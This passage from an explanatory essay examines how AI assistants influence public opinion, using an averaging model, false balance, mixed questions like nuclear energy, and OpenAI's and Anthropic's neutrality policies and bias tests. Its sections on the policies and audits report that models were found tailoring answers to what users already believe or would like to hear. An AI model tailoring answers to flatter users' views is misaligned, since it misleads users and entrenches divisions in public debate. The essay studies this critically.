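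The earlier example of residents' traffic estimates shows the drawback of blanket caution. When residents gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.2, a typical resident's estimate was off by about 8 points and the group's average by 1.6. If blanket caution halved that weight to 0.1, the group's error would fall slightly, to 1.3 points, but the typical resident's would rise to about 9.

Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its influence, so general warnings are no substitute for explaining specific doubts. If an assistant writes "Estimates range from 8% to 20%, mainly because nobody knows how many drivers will switch to the bus," a resident learns how much to trust the number and what to ask the council.

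### When breadth and accuracy conflict

Presenting both sides broadens a person's view of an open question but can make them less accurate on a settled one. Journalists call this mistake false balance. In the averaging model, suppose the truth lies at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, with 80% of people at 1 and the other 20% at 9. The average belief is 2.6. If an answer has a weight of 0.2, one that treats the matter as undecided, at 5, moves the average to 3.1, while a clear answer at 0 moves it to 2.1. Both answers reduce the spread by a fifth, so a researcher who measured only convergence could not tell which one made people more accurate.

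Whether it is fair to charge low-paid drivers the same as everyone else is an open question of values. A good answer would give the relevant facts, such as what the charge would cost a night worker in a month and who breathes the dirtiest air. It would then explain why some people think everyone should pay equally for the road space they use, and why others think a fair charge depends on income. It would not pick a side, because that would replace the user's values with the model's, though someone who wants a verdict may find this frustrating.

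"Do vaccines cause autism?" needs a different treatment. The answer is no. Large studies in several countries have found no link, and *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper that started the scare. An answer can add breadth by explaining why people came to worry, without presenting the worry as one of two credible positions. In a measure of Overton pluralism, a plain "no" covers only 50% of the reference set if the set contains every position that people support, including the false one, but 100% if it contains only defensible positions.

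Many questions combine parts that have fairly clear answers with parts that are disputed. "Is nuclear energy bad?" is partly a question about safety, and the evidence is fairly clear that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. What new plants will cost and how long they will take to build are disputed. How to weigh a small risk of a serious accident against lower emissions is a question of values. A single verdict would hide the dispute and the value judgment, while a list of pros and cons would make the safety comparison look more doubtful than it is. An assistant should probably address each part separately and say how sure the evidence allows it to be.

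This method still requires someone to decide which parts are settled. A system that treats an open question as settled pushes everyone toward a view that may be wrong, which is the more dangerous mistake when experts share a blind spot. The opposite mistake makes false claims look respectable and is more dangerous when delay leads to deaths. Google's consensus rule for featured snippets leans toward treating questions as settled, and if applied to politics or ethics, it would present majority opinion as the answer.

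### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which addresses tailoring directly. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also instructs models to avoid steering users with an agenda. In the averaging model, this means OpenAI wants β to be close to zero unless the user chooses otherwise.

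Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. On political topics, the company wants Claude to act somewhat like a civil servant or a mediator, giving balanced information on contested questions, using neutral terms and generally not volunteering its opinions on divisive issues. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state it plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic also warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

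The two policies would lead to similar answers in most ordinary cases but differ more in method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for outsiders to check whether a model has complied. Good judgment matters more for mixed questions, such as the one about nuclear energy, which no rule classifies in advance. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

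In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these when appropriate. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. On this view, an assistant could broaden an answer about caffeine's risks by including its benefits, but it should not replace the user's question with a different one without saying so.

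OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which describes what the company wants from them, according to Newsroom America. The audits that found tailoring are from January to April 2026, before the latest revision, so they can't show whether the revision made a difference. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, which is a reason not to expect a sudden change.

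Both companies also run their own tests. OpenAI measures particular behaviors, including whether the model expresses political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side. It never defines bias, as the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out. Anthropic's test, published in late 2025, pairs requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. A model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether Claude refused either request.

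A paired test can miss the tailoring that keeps people's beliefs apart. If a chatbot gave each side an equally good case for what that side already believed, it would look even-handed on the main comparison, though it would lose marks for ignoring the opposing arguments. OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring β because it varies how slanted the question is. But both tests score only the text, so neither company has to show that readers know more about the other side or hold more accurate beliefs. DeliberationBench shows that such a test is feasible.

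### Who chooses the considerations

Even a balanced answer can make many people depend on one system's choice of what to cover. Suppose the standard answer about the congestion charge treats both sides fairly on traffic, air quality, shop trade and the cost to low-paid drivers, but omits the cameras that would record every car. Residents who care about privacy may never think to raise it, and the council may conclude that nobody minds the cameras.

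How serious this is depends on whether people add the answer's considerations to their own or rely on the answer alone. If there are ten relevant considerations and each resident of a large town knows two of them, roughly at random, the residents together know all ten. If everyone then reads the same four and adds them, the average resident knows about five, and the residents together still know all ten. If everyone relies only on the answer, each resident knows four, twice as many as before, but the other six disappear from the debate. Measures of individual breadth would improve in both cases.

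In the snippet experiment, about a third of readers took up a new kind of reason, which suggests that people absorb what they are given but doesn't show that they drop what they knew. Newspapers and search rankings also determined which considerations most people came across, and a page of links doesn't guarantee that anyone reads about a particular one, such as privacy. But someone who opened the third link might have found an argument that the first two left out, and a reader of a single answer is less likely to find one by chance.

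Developers could restore some of that chance by having each answer include the most important considerations and draw the rest at random from a longer list. In the averaging model, this random variation hardly weakens the pull toward agreement, and the town would keep more of its reasons in circulation. But two neighbors who compared their answers might trust the system less, and someone could miss a consideration that would have mattered to them. None of the evidence here tests this idea.

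Another option is to let more people choose the reference set of viewpoints. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the set depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible and how the judges' disagreements were handled. It suggests letting the set vary between groups. A rural district and a city could then have different sets for the same policy. But if the groups also differ in their opinions, this will bring back some of the tailoring to existing beliefs that developers had removed.

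OpenAI has invited the public to help shape how its models behave because, it says, "the defaults of a model are powerful". It also expects that no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone. Public input may well catch omissions such as the cameras, especially if the company asks people who expect to lose from a policy. But the millions who never took part would still get whatever list resulted.
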